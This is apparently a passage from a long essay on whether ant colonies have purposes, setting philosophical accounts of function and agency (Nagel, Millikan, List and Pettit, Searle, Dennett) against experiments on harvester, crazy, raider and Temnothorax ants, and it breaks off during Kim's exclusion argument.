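Feedback in this sense does not easily account for two kinds of purposeful behaviour. A frog's tongue reaches a fly too quickly for the frog to adjust its aim. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may need feedback, and these claims are hard to reconcile. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described the second case, a cat waiting by an empty mousehole. The cat is surely waiting for a mouse, even though no signal from a mouse is guiding it.

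Later writers therefore looked at a system's behaviour over many trials. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance, features the philosopher Ernest Nagel called plasticity and persistence. They are easier to test for than the presence of a signal, and biologists have tested for them in real colonies. But boiling water also shows both. It reaches 100°C whether it starts at 20°C or 60°C, and if a cold egg lowers its temperature, it returns to 100°C. An adjustable target doesn't distinguish a thermostat from boiling water either, because a pressure cooker raises the boiling point to about 120°C.

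Nagel's solution was to require that the correcting part and the thing it corrects for could have varied independently. A boiler comes on in cold weather only because a wire connects it to the thermostat, and if someone cuts the wire, the boiler will stop responding to the weather. Boiling water has no such wire, because the fast molecules that escape as steam carry the extra heat away. The link between hungry larvae and busy foragers is more like the wire, since ants could have ignored begging. Nagel's condition classifies these cases as expected, but it makes purpose depend on how a system produces its steady result as well as on the result.

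### What the ancestors did

Bennett asks why anyone should expect an animal that has run, swum and climbed for food to dig for it next, since its past successes could be a coincidence. He answers that the prediction would be justified if the animal had learned from experience, or if it had inherited many different mechanisms for getting food because animals with them survived. So even an account that starts from prediction leads to questions about history.

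Other philosophers define purpose entirely by a thing's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. His 1976 version, quoted by Godfrey-Smith, has two parts: "X is there because it does Z", and Z results from X's being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, and pumping results from having a heart.

This account was too simple. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but breathes the escaping gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak remains because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, but releasing gas isn't the leak's purpose. A hurricane is another counterexample. Its warm centre persists because it draws in moist air, and it draws in moist air because it is warm.

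Ruth Millikan's account, first published in 1984, excludes both by requiring a line of descent. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says roughly that a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and it exists partly because they did it. Leaks and hurricanes are not copies of earlier ones that succeeded. Millikan says that clouds have no purpose, even though they produce rain. Robert Cummins uses "function" for this kind of contribution to a larger system, such as the water cycle, and Millikan (2021) calls his sense "different but equally legitimate". Boiling water has no proper function either, although a cook may have a purpose for boiling it.

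Things can also get functions from whatever produced them. A thermostat's purpose comes from the people who made it. A scent trail to a particular picnic has a purpose, even though no earlier colony found that picnic, because trail-laying has the function of making trails to food. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory based on selection needs functions of this kind.

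On this account, trail-following gets its purpose from its evolutionary history, whereas Hofstadter's Anteater sees purpose vanish when he takes the long view of evolution. For the colony as a whole to have aims, selection must have favoured some colony-wide arrangement because of what it did for colonies, and not just useful habits in individual ants.

Theories that base purpose on a thing's history can explain why it still has a purpose it can't fulfil, which is difficult for theories based only on what it does now. For example, a diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans.

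Millikan also accepts that if scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart and eyes would have no purpose. The heart would beat and the eyes would guide the double, but neither would have the right history. She compares the heart to fool's gold. Feedback and flexible behaviour, she says, are marks of purpose, as litmus paper turning red is a mark of acid, and in the real world things that show these marks in any complexity always have the right history too. Her critics point out that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. She replies that she is describing what purpose turned out to be, much as chemists found that water is H₂O, not what people have in mind when they use the word.

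### Order that nobody selected

A colony's collective behaviour may be orderly, and may have evolved, without serving a purpose. In some ant species, activity in the nest rises and falls in short cycles. Single workers show no such rhythm, and it grows stronger as more ants are together. The rhythm may have no function, even though it seems likely to help the colony.

Cole (2002), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Systems*, used a computer model to show why this doesn't follow. Each model ant became active from time to time and then gradually calmed down. Four rules, each on or off, determined whether active and inactive ants could affect their neighbours' activity. Earlier work had shown that the cycles depended on just one of these rules, which let active ants stimulate other active ants.

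Cole began with 1,000 colonies of three workers each and all the rules off. Colonies left more offspring if a worker could cross the nest quickly, on the assumption that food and information would then travel faster. The cycles themselves had no effect on reproduction. They were a side effect of a rule that spread to nearly every colony within 500 generations, along with one other, because it was associated with faster crossings.

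Cole assumed in his model that activity cycles are useless, to see whether they would evolve anyway. He did not conclude that real cycles are useless, and other researchers have suggested ways in which they could help a colony. A side effect can also become useful later, or it can be slightly harmful and persist because it comes with something valuable. Cole contrasts ant colonies with ripples in sand, which are also orderly but can't evolve, because grains of sand don't produce more grains with slightly different rules. Inheritance makes it possible for a colony's order to have a purpose, but doesn't guarantee one. On Millikan's account, the ants' stimulation of each other in Cole's model has a function, but the resulting rhythm does not.

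### A committee that disagrees with its members

Another way to identify purposes is by the roles that a system's internal states play. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system with some states that represent how things are, others that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. The states can be made of anything, so a group of people can be an agent. The obvious objection is that "what the group thinks" is just shorthand for what most of its members think.

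List and Pettit's best-known reply uses a voting problem. Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, must judge whether a bridge is unsafe. They vote on two premises that together imply it is unsafe.

| | The cracks are growing | If the cracks are growing, the bridge is unsafe | The bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

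Each engineer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the committee wants to give reasons for its decisions and stick to them, it can't follow the majority on everything. One solution is to vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them. The committee then declares the bridge unsafe, although two of its three members disagree. With three premises, each rejected by a different engineer, the committee could reach a conclusion that every member rejects.

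The votes on the conclusion alone are not enough to work out the committee's view. The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group opinions if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all voters alike and treats all propositions alike. The committee's view still follows from the individual votes on all the propositions and the procedure, so it is weakly emergent.

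The case shows that "what the group thinks" can differ from what its members think. It is less informative about ants, because the engineers understand the question, have chosen a procedure and can notice and correct an inconsistency, while ants hold no opinions about what the colony should do. To count as an agent in List and Pettit's sense, a colony would need some collective states that track its surroundings and others that set what it pursues. A thermostat has a simple version of each, since its metal strip bends with the temperature and its dial sets the target. A hurricane and a pan of water have states that vary with their surroundings, but none that sets a target.

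### Purpose in the eye of the observer

John Searle thought that all such accounts confuse having a purpose with behaving as if one had it. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002) distinguishes features that are intrinsic to a thing from features that depend on an observer. A rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses or regards it as one. Similarly, it might even be useful to say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but the nail doesn't compute anything.

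The address was about computation. Some cognitive scientists explain an intelligent process by dividing it into simpler ones until only switches between 0 and 1 are left. They concede that the higher levels are, in Searle's words, "all just as-if". Searle argued that the lowest level is as-if too, because a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody interprets it that way. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he also distinguished real aims from as-if ones. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to find the easiest route to the bottom, but nobody thinks it is really trying.

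For Searle, then, none of the four examples has a purpose of its own. The thermostat has a purpose only because people give it one. Individual ants might have real desires if they are conscious, but that wouldn't give the colony any. He treated biological functions similarly. The heart does pump blood, but calling pumping its function adds our own judgement that survival matters.

Functionalists reply that any system whose states have the right causes and effects has real purposes. Searle argued that this view leads to absurdity, because the molecules in a large enough wall must, under some description, be running the word processor WordStar. The usual reply is that a computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, whereas nothing in the wall would have changed to match. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably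 exclude the wall, but said that someone would still have to interpret the computer's states.

This last point is less convincing for goals than for computation. A voltage stands for 0 or 1 only by convention, but a colony that gets back to its food after someone blocks its path would do so even if nobody were watching. The observer chooses which behaviour to study but doesn't determine the result. Searle could reply that returning to food isn't the same as wanting it, which would shift the dispute to what wanting adds.

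Searle and Dennett also disagree about whether a pattern can be a cause. Searle said that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the physical material that carries it. Dennett's counterexample is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The difference depends much more on how many people can understand the sign than on the colour of its letters. He concludes that if changing what people believe reliably changes what they do, belief is a cause in the ordinary scientific sense.

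Wanting something might require experience as well as purposeful behaviour. In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined that the government of China gave each citizen a two-way radio and had them act as the neurons of one brain, connected to an artificial body. For an hour, the nation would have the same organisation as a human mind. Block doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything, and he used the example to argue against the functionalist theory of mental states.

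Block's example is about experience, which is a separate question from purpose. If the body reached for a cup and tried again after someone moved it, the behaviour would pass Dennett's test and Nagel's, whether or not the nation felt thirsty. So someone can share Block's doubts and still think that an ant colony has goals. Searle would reject this separation, because he held that only a being capable of consciousness can really want anything.

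### Where the accounts part

These accounts disagree about some behaviour of army ants, which are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants in front. A group that loses contact with the main column can follow its own trail in a circle, sometimes until most of the ants die. An observer who assumed that the group wanted food or safety would predict its movements badly, while one who knew the trail-following rule would predict them well. Each ant corrects its course to stay on the trail, but the group isn't getting closer to anything. Dennett and the feedback theorists therefore have little reason to say that the circling group has a goal. Millikan can say that trail-following still has the purpose of keeping the ants together on a raid, but is failing to achieve it.

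The disagreement reverses for a colony that formed by pure accident, like Millikan's imaginary double. It would find food and repair its nest as well as any other colony, so it would have the same goals under every account based on present behaviour, but none under Millikan's. Observing the colony could not settle the dispute, because it would match an ordinary colony in every present detail. The dispute is about whether a theory of purpose should explain what a system will do or how it came to do it.

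Evidence matters more once someone has chosen an account of purpose. For Dennett, the useful experiment would have two observers, with equal time and information, predict how a colony will respond to a new obstacle. One would reason from the colony's needs and the other from the ants' rules. If the second always predicted just as well with no more effort, attributing goals to the colony would not improve predictions. A feedback theorist would instead look for the signal that drives the correction and block it. For example, if nurses kept bringing the right amount of food to larvae that could no longer beg, begging would not be the signal that controls the supply.

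Millikan's account requires evidence about reproduction. Biologists could compare colonies with inherited differences in a collective pattern, such as Cole's activity cycles, and count their daughter colonies. If stronger cycles led to more daughter colonies, other traits being equal, and this had helped the cycles persist, the cycles would have a function after all. List and Pettit's account requires evidence of two kinds of collective state. A colony might provide it by registering a food source equally well when hungry and when full, but exploiting it only when hungry.

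None of these results would persuade Searle that a colony really wants anything. He would need to know whether it is conscious, and there is no generally accepted theory of which physical systems are conscious.

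## What experiments on real ant colonies show

Biologists can test most of these accounts of purpose on living colonies, because they can watch single ants and the whole colony at the same time. Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford University, has studied red harvester ants in the New Mexico desert since the 1980s. Stanford Magazine's *Life in the Colonies* (2002) describes her site, where about 300 colonies gather seeds on 25 acres. A queen can live for 20 years and a worker for only one. A colony grows from around 4,000 workers at three years old to around 10,000 at six.

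### Harvester ants and the rate of meetings

Workers switch between tasks, which Gordon divides into foraging, patrolling, maintaining the nest and sorting refuse. According to Mitchell, who summarises Gordon's findings, an ant's choice depends on what she comes across and how often she meets ants doing each task. She can smell another ant's task by touching that ant with her antennae. An idle ant that meets many maintenance workers becomes more likely to join them, and a maintenance worker that meets many foragers carrying seeds becomes more likely to forage.

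To test whether the contacts themselves cause the change, Gordon and Michael Greene replaced ants with tiny glass beads. Patrollers are the first ants out each morning, and foragers normally wait for them to return safely. Gordon writes in Boston Review that foragers left the nest when they met beads coated with the patrollers' scent at the right rate. She compares the colony to an office where people exchange meaningless text messages and respond only to how many they get. The comparison goes slightly too far, because the beads needed the right scent as well as the right rate.

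In another experiment, Gordon put toothpicks around nests. More ants took up maintenance work and helped clear the toothpicks away. Older colonies responded this way more reliably than younger ones, even though their workers were no older. Gordon thinks this is because older colonies are larger, so each ant meets more nestmates and gets a better sample of what the colony is doing.

Suppose that 20% of the ants a worker meets are normally doing maintenance, and that the toothpicks raise this to 30%. In ten meetings, the worker would meet 3 maintenance ants on average instead of 2, but chance alone typically shifts the count by more than 1. In 100 meetings, the average would rise from 20 to 30, and chance typically shifts the count by only 4 or 5. An ant following the same rule would therefore respond more reliably in a busier nest, where it meets more ants.

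The result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, a larger colony might have more idle ants near the entrance. Thomas Seeley, a behavioural ecologist at Cornell University, told Stanford Magazine in 2002 that most of Gordon's ideas had yet to be established. He thought too little was known about the inside of a nest, or about an ant's nervous system, for a computer model of a colony to be useful.

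### How many foragers leave the nest

Ten years later, Gordon and two colleagues published a model of one part of the colony, the queue of foragers at the nest entrance. Ants lose water while searching for seeds in the desert, and the colony can replace it only from the fats in the seeds. Sending out many foragers is therefore worthwhile only when seeds are easy to find. *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions to Leave* points out that no ant assesses the food supply as a whole. But a forager usually searches until she finds a seed and then goes straight home, so foragers return more often when seeds are plentiful.

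*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) reports 62 trials on 13 colonies. In each trial, the researchers stopped foragers from returning to the nest for about three minutes. Fewer ants left the nest, although the supply of seeds hadn't changed. Departures recovered, after a delay, once the researchers let the foragers return.

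The model divides time into short steps. In step n, A(n) foragers return with food and D(n) leave. The expected number of departures, α(n), follows the rule

α(n) = α(n−1) − q × D(n−1) + c × A(n) − d,

except that it never falls below a small minimum. Each returning forager raises the rate by c. Each departing forager lowers it by q, because she leaves fewer ants waiting at the entrance. The last term, d, makes the effect of old meetings fade.

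The researchers set q to 0.05 and d to 0. If c is also 0.05 and 0.8 ants return per step, departures settle at about 0.8 per step. If returns then stop, the expected rate falls by 5% per step, so it halves in about 14 steps. So the foragers respond the same way to a shortage of returning ants as they would to a shortage of seeds.

The simulated departures resembled the real ones, but the researchers chose the value of c that best fitted each trial, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence for the model. The simulated ants also followed the rate of returns more closely than real ants did. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that differences in nest shape could explain part of this gap.

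### Trails as shared memory

Many other ant species lay scent trails to food. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues in Brussels studied how a colony of Argentine ants comes to prefer one trail. The ants had to cross a bridge that split into two equal branches and then rejoined. They used both branches at first, but most of the traffic soon moved to one branch, which varied between trials.

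The researchers described each ant's choice with a formula. If A ants have already taken the first branch and B the second, the chance that the next ant takes the first is

(k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n).

The larger k is, the more scent it takes to outweigh the ants' tendency to choose at random, and the larger n is, the more sharply they respond to a difference in scent. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fitted the experiments. With these values, after 30 passages on one branch and 10 on the other, the next ant's chance of taking the busier branch is 50²/(50² + 30²), or about 0.74.

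The effect of a three-to-one lead depends on the amount of scent. After 3 passages on one branch and 1 on the other, the next ant has a 0.55 chance of taking the busier branch, which is less than that branch's 0.75 share of past traffic. After 300 and 100 passages, the chance is 0.88, and the lead grows. With these values, even a slight lead tends to grow once the two branches have had about 40 passages between them. If n were 1, the next ant's choice would always be more even than the past traffic, and the colony would go on using both branches.

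The trail works as a shared memory. It records where earlier ants went and guides later ones, although no ant has counted the traffic. Mitchell describes the trails and their strengths as a good model of the food the foragers have found so far. This record is on the ground, whereas the knowledge in Hofstadter's colony was in the positions of the ants. If someone swapped the surfaces of the two branches, the colony's preference would switch to the other branch.

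A colony may also need a minimum size before it can have such a preference. In the simulations of *The Trail Less Traveled*, ants could not distinguish trails with similar amounts of scent. Below a certain number of foragers, the colony divided its foraging about as evenly as if the ants had not recruited each other. The minimum number of foragers rose in proportion to the smallest difference an ant could detect.

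When one branch was longer than the other, Deneubourg's ants usually settled on the shorter one. Ants that happened to take the shorter branch got back sooner, so scent built up faster on that branch. But if the researchers added the short branch after a trail had formed on the long one, most of the ants stayed on the long one. A likely reason is that few ants tried the new branch. According to the formula, with 300 passages on the old branch and none on the new one, only about 1 ant in 257 would try it.

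The same thing happened with food in another experiment by the Brussels group. Black garden ants formed a trail to a weak sugar solution, and when the researchers then offered a much richer one elsewhere, the colony failed to switch. The ants could tell the two apart, since they chose the richer source when both were there from the start. But the trail, which acted as the colony's shared memory, was too strong for the new information to change it. Pavement ants, which lead groups of nestmates to food as well as laying trails, did switch.

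Following a trail can also be fatal, as when army ants walk in a circle. In 1921, the naturalist William Beebe described one circle in British Guiana that was about 370 metres around. Each lap took an ant about two and a half hours, and the procession lasted two days, until most of the ants were dead.

### Colonies against single ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies in rock crevices and acorns, and often have to find a new home. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, describes how they choose one. A scout that likes a site leads one nestmate there. The nestmate judges the site for herself and may go back to lead another ant to it. Good sites gain supporters faster than poor ones. When enough ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

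Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether this process avoids a mistake that people and other animals make. A shopper choosing between two good products may change her preference when a shop adds a decoy, a third product that is similar to one of them but clearly worse, which makes that one look better. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that the 26 colonies in the study divided about equally between two nests. Because these ants prefer dark nests, the researchers then added a decoy such as a nest that resembled one of the two but was even brighter inside. The decoy changed the preferences of isolated ants but not of whole colonies.

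A likely reason is that many scouts in a colony visit only one site, so they never make the comparison that misleads a lone ant. The colony compares the sites by how quickly each gains supporters. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that isolated ants took longer to move when two nests were similar, although a wrong choice would then do them little harm, whereas colonies took less time. The same mechanism may explain this difference.

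Colonies don't always do better than single ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and two colleagues offered ants two nests and varied the difference in brightness between them. Colonies chose the darker, better nest more often than isolated ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Yong reports that on the easiest choices, single ants were correct about 90% of the time and colonies about 80%.

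If ants in a colony voted independently, this would be very surprising. A majority of seven independent voters who were each right 90% of the time would be right 99.7% of the time. But scouts recruit each other, so if several happen to find the bright nest first, they may gather enough support to start the move before others have found the dark one. A lone ant has to visit both nests herself, and can easily tell them apart when the difference is large.

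These contests are slightly unfair to the single ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that a worker rarely makes such decisions alone, and that natural selection has not shaped her for solitary life. The results are still good evidence that a colony's choice isn't simply a stronger version of an individual ant's choice. They also show that recruitment can correct one kind of error and cause another.

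### A threshold that rises with colony size

Gordon's older colonies were also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size from other differences. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, avoided this problem by using clonal raider ants. This species has no queens, and its workers produce genetically near-identical daughters, so they could form colonies of different sizes from ants of the same age and clonal line.

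Researchers placed each colony on a surface at 26°C and raised the temperature for 15 minutes at a time. If it became hot enough, the ants left the nest together in a column. Colonies of 36 ants did this about half the time at 34°C. When the researchers compared colonies of 10 to 200 ants, larger colonies left at higher temperatures.

Two common explanations of collective sensing don't predict this. If the colony averaged many rough estimates of the temperature, a larger colony would leave at a more consistent temperature, but the average would be the same. If more ants meant more chances for one to raise the alarm, a larger colony would leave at a lower temperature.

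Gal and Kronauer's own model has two stages. In the first few minutes, each ant becomes agitated or stays calm according to her own tolerance of heat. After that, agitated ants excite the others and calm ants restrain them, until nearly all of them are in the same state. The colony leaves if the share of agitated ants at the end of the first stage is above

N × J_r / (J_p + N × J_r),

where N is the number of ants, J_p is the strength of the excitation and J_r is the strength of the restraint. The restraint grows with N because it might come from a scent that builds up as more calm ants release it. The excitation doesn't, because it might come from touch, and an ant in a crowded nest can touch only so many neighbours.

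For example, if J_p is 100 times J_r, a colony of 10 ants leaves when more than 9% of them are agitated. The threshold is 50% for a colony of 100 and 67% for a colony of 200. If the ants' own limits average 34°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, the three colonies will leave at about 31.3°C, 34°C and 34.9°C, and no ant has to know how large its colony is.

The threshold is a property of the colony in the same way that 35 users was a property of Hofstadter's computer. The evidence for the model is less complete than the evidence for the effect, because nobody has identified the restraining scent, and other interactions that grow with colony size in the same way would also fit. The researchers suggest that moving may be more of a burden for a large colony, which would make a higher threshold useful, but they did not test this.

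### Carrying a load through a maze

Longhorn crazy ants are about 3 millimetres long and work together to carry food much larger than themselves. Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015), in *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, filmed them to find out which ants steer. An ant that has just taken hold of the load usually has good information about the way home, and the load turns in the direction she pulls. Her influence lasts only 5 to 20 seconds, by which time another ant has usually arrived. It probably fades because the load blocks her antennae and her information goes out of date.

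On average, about one ant was steering at any time. Ants that held on for the whole journey had no more influence than the others. When the researchers moved a load and its carriers to a clean board, away from any informed ants, the load wandered. The group therefore needs leaders, but no particular ant has to lead for long. It also needs the right amount of conformity. In the researchers' model, ants that conform too little pull against each other, while ants that conform too much don't respond to a newcomer.

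Some of the same researchers later gave ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. Each had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The most obvious move, pushing the long end of the T straight through, doesn't work. Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports teams of one, about seven or about 80 ants, and of one, six to nine or 26 people. The ants treated the load as food, and their nest was beyond the last slit. Some groups of people had to wear masks and sunglasses and work without speaking or gesturing.

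*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) found that larger groups of ants did better but larger groups of people did not. Giancotti quotes the paper at length in a blog post, *My Notes on*, and says that very few single ants solved the puzzle, compared with about half of the small groups and all of the large ones. About 60% of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, but only 17% of silent groups did. Among groups that could talk, 75% did, although they spent a lot of time discussing what to do. People still did better than ants on average.

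The large groups of ants succeeded because their load tended to keep moving in the same direction. A newly attached ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already going. When 80 ants are pulling, no single ant can easily change the load's direction, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. A load pulled by only seven ants wanders and gets stuck. Dreyer and colleagues describe the large groups' persistence as an emergent short-term memory. It is a memory only in the sense that the direction of the ants' pulling preserves information about where the load was just going. This memory contains no plan of the maze, and the ants follow the same rules whatever the maze's shape.

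### Clearing a path for a load that may not exist

In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025) report behaviour in the same species that looks even more like planning. While some ants carry a large piece of food, others clear gravel from the route to the nest before the load arrives. The gravel doesn't obstruct the ants that clear it.

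The researchers replaced the gravel with small beads and recorded 292 removals. The ants mostly took beads about 4 centimetres from the load, on the side facing the nest, and dropped them out of the way. This was useful because beads delayed the load, which took a median of 13 seconds to pass through an empty corridor but 182 seconds when the ants first had to clear it. Ants removed a median of about 58 beads when the food was in one large piece, but only 2 when the same kind of food was in crumbs that one ant could carry.

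Scent marks triggered the bead removal, although an observer might conclude that the ants were thinking about the load. Of 18 bead-removing ants that the researchers followed, only 8 had touched the load. An ant that finds food too large to carry alone marks the ground with scent as she goes to fetch others. The researchers examined 155 occasions on which an ant touched a bead, and in 97% of the cases where she removed it, another ant had left a fresh mark nearby within the previous two seconds. The number of other ants she had met did not affect whether she removed the bead.

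Fonio and colleagues then offered the ants tuna oil, which made them lay a lot of scent but gave them nothing to carry. Some ants cleared beads anyway. The researchers conclude that no individual ant represents the purpose of the clearing, and that the behaviour is goal-directed only at the level of the group.

The first conclusion is well supported. The second is harder to establish, because the tuna experiment also counts against a colony-level plan. If the colony as a whole represented a load on its way home, it had no reason to clear a path when there was no load. Instead, the colony clears paths in response to scent marks, which is useful because large loads normally produce many marks. However, clearing a path when there is no load shows what triggers the behavior but doesn't settle what the behavior is for. People also press light switches during a power cut, and nobody concludes that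 they never have a purpose in pressing them.

### Whether colonies really have no leader

The steering ants show that "no leader" is too strong if it means that no ant ever has more influence than others. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* calls the crazy ants' method "follow-the-leader" and contrasts it with that of weaver ants, which agree on a direction without leaders. Influence can be uneven in other tasks too. Fonio and colleagues followed 167 ants clearing beads and found that 42 of them did 70% of the work. The title of *A small number of workers with specific personality traits perform tool use* states a similar finding for another species. Patrolling harvester ants affect the whole colony. If researchers remove them early enough in the morning, the foragers stay in all day.

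Ant colonies can coordinate their work without a queen, the most obvious candidate for a permanent leader. Harvester workers carry on as usual for about a year after their queen dies, until the last of them die too. Clonal raider ants never have a queen, yet they coordinate their evacuations. In some species, such as the black garden ant, the queen does affect the whole colony, because her scent keeps the workers' ovaries from developing. But workers can't learn from such a general signal where to forage or when to repair a wall.

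The workers and young also control the queen. *The Ants Chapter 9* reports that a fire ant queen lays more eggs when the colony has more larvae in their last stage of growth. Researchers added dye to food, and the dye passed from these larvae to the nurses and then into the queen's eggs. The number of larvae thus helps determine how many new larvae there are a month later, with the queen as one step in the process.

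None of these ants is a central controller. An ant that steers a load for ten seconds has information about the way home, but none about the rest of the colony.

### How real colonies differ from Hofstadter's

In "Ant Fugue", signals carry specialists to wherever the colony lacks them. Harvester ants more often fill a shortage by changing jobs. When a nest needs more foragers, maintenance workers who meet enough successful foragers can become foragers themselves. This makes the colony more flexible than Hofstadter's, but it also means that less of the colony's knowledge is in the distribution of ants by kind, and much of it is in what the ants are currently doing and how often they meet.

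Some species do have castes that differ in build, and their proportions can be self-regulating. In one species of *Pheidole*, large workers release a scent that makes larvae less likely to grow into large workers, so the more large workers there are, the fewer new ones develop. This is closer to Hofstadter's picture, but it changes how larvae grow over days or weeks, which is far too slow to be part of a conversation.

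About a third of the workers in a large harvester ant colony are idle at any time. Gordon suggests that the idle ants may keep the network of contacts from overreacting. Hofstadter's Anteater never mentions idle ants, although they would be easy to add to his model.

The largest difference is that no experiment has found active symbols. The closest things to symbols are scent marks, which Fonio and colleagues call external representations of the load's possible routes. Marks can lead ants to lay more marks, much as one of Hofstadter's symbols sets off another. But a mark affects only ants that reach it before it fades. Fonio and colleagues write that a cognitive system should be able to manipulate its representations separately from acting on the world, and that they did not test whether colonies can. Aunt Hillary would need that ability to think about the Anteater while he was away.

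### Mitchell's four principles

Mitchell compared ant colonies with the immune system and proposed four principles that she thought would apply to other decentralised systems, including brains. The first is that information about the whole system is in the statistics and changing patterns of its parts. No ant can see all of these statistics, but Mitchell argues that the ants read them together. Each ant samples the few nestmates and scents around it and acts when the sample passes some threshold.

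*The Ants Chapter 9* describes an experiment on fire ants. Adult workers live mainly on sugars, while larvae need protein. Foragers collected more honey when researchers starved them. When researchers starved the nurses or larvae but fed the foragers well, the foragers brought back more vegetable oil and egg yolk, even though they had not visited the hungry larvae. Other workers take the food from the foragers and pass it on, and they become slower to accept a food that the ants inside no longer want. A forager carrying oil can therefore sense how much the colony wants it from how quickly another worker takes it.

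Mitchell's second principle is that randomness is essential, because a limited number of ants could not otherwise explore so many possibilities. The third is that the system searches by a parallel terraced scan, as Copycat does. The fourth is that bottom-up exploration and top-down guidance continually affect each other. Ants explore when they wander at random and use what the colony has already found when they follow a trail. The balance between the two went wrong when the trail kept black garden ants going to weak sugar.

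She calls the result "self-awareness", meaning that a system contains information about its overall state and uses that information to control its parts. She expects the objection that "self-regulation" would be a better term, because colonies are not conscious in the way brains are. She thinks this is probably true, but replies that the objector must then explain precisely what the difference is.

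Her definition is so broad that a heating system with a thermostat nearly meets it. Even without a theory of consciousness, we can name a difference between a person and a colony. A person can notice that she is hungry, tell a friend, and plan a meal for the next day. In the fire ants, information about hunger affects only which food the workers accept and collect. The word "self-awareness" would be easier to defend if a colony could use this information for several unrelated things, including some it wasn't already doing.

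### Which tests of purpose colonies pass

Colonies do best on the feedback test. In the model of harvester ant foraging, the rate at which foragers leave the nest rises or falls with the weighted difference between returns and departures. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* describes the same behaviour as a form of control that engineers also use. Colonies also meet Nagel's extra condition, that the correcting part could have varied independently of what it corrects for. Experimenters used glass beads to send foragers out when no patrollers had come back, much as someone could start a boiler by touching two wires together. Boiling water doesn't meet the condition because it has no separate signal that could be faked in this way.

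The evidence about natural selection is also good. In 2013, Gordon reported in *Nature* how many daughter colonies each of her harvester ant colonies had produced. The more successful colonies tended to forage less on dry days, when ants lose the most water while searching. She also found signs that daughter colonies resembled their parent colonies in how they foraged on such days. The amount of foraging is a property of the colony, so these findings are close to what Millikan's account requires. However, the link between foraging and success is a correlation in a wild population, and something else about the successful colonies could explain part of it. Gordon writes in *Boston Review* that "the colony has no central purpose", yet in an interview, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, she says that selection shapes how ants interact "because the outcome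 has a function". The two statements are compatible if the purpose belongs to the whole arrangement and not to any part of the colony.

The results on Dennett's test are mixed. Someone who assumes that a colony wants food and a safe nest will make many correct predictions with little effort, but will be wrong about the tuna oil and the weak sugar, where someone who knows the local rules could predict the results. Nobody has yet fairly compared two such observers over a wide range of situations. Colonies more plausibly meet Bennett's unity condition, because changing what they collect, recruiting carriers and clearing a path have different triggers but all help to feed the colony.

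List and Pettit require an agent to have some states that represent the world and others that set what it pursues. Trails are a fair example of the first kind, and the hunger of fire ant nurses and larvae of the second. No experiment has found a stored description of a wanted outcome like the ones the General Problem Solver (GPS) used. A crazy ant's scent marks, for example, show a route to the nest but don't describe a load that has arrived there.

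## Whether a group does causal work beyond its members

A crazy ant clears a bead from the path because another ant has just left a scent mark nearby. That mark has a local cause too, and so does every other movement in the colony. The individual ants then seem to cause everything the colony does, and the colony's need for food seems to cause nothing more, though we might still find it convenient to say that the colony wants food.

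### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this worry precise in his exclusion argument, which is about minds and brains but applies equally to colonies. Suppose a food shortage in the nest seems to send more foragers out.

1. The shortage depends entirely on the ants and their stores, so it can't change unless some of them change.
2. The states and positions of the ants and stores are enough to make each forager leave.
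3. An event doesn't normally have two separate causes that are each enough to produce it.
4. So if the shortage is something separate from those states and positions, it causes nothing.

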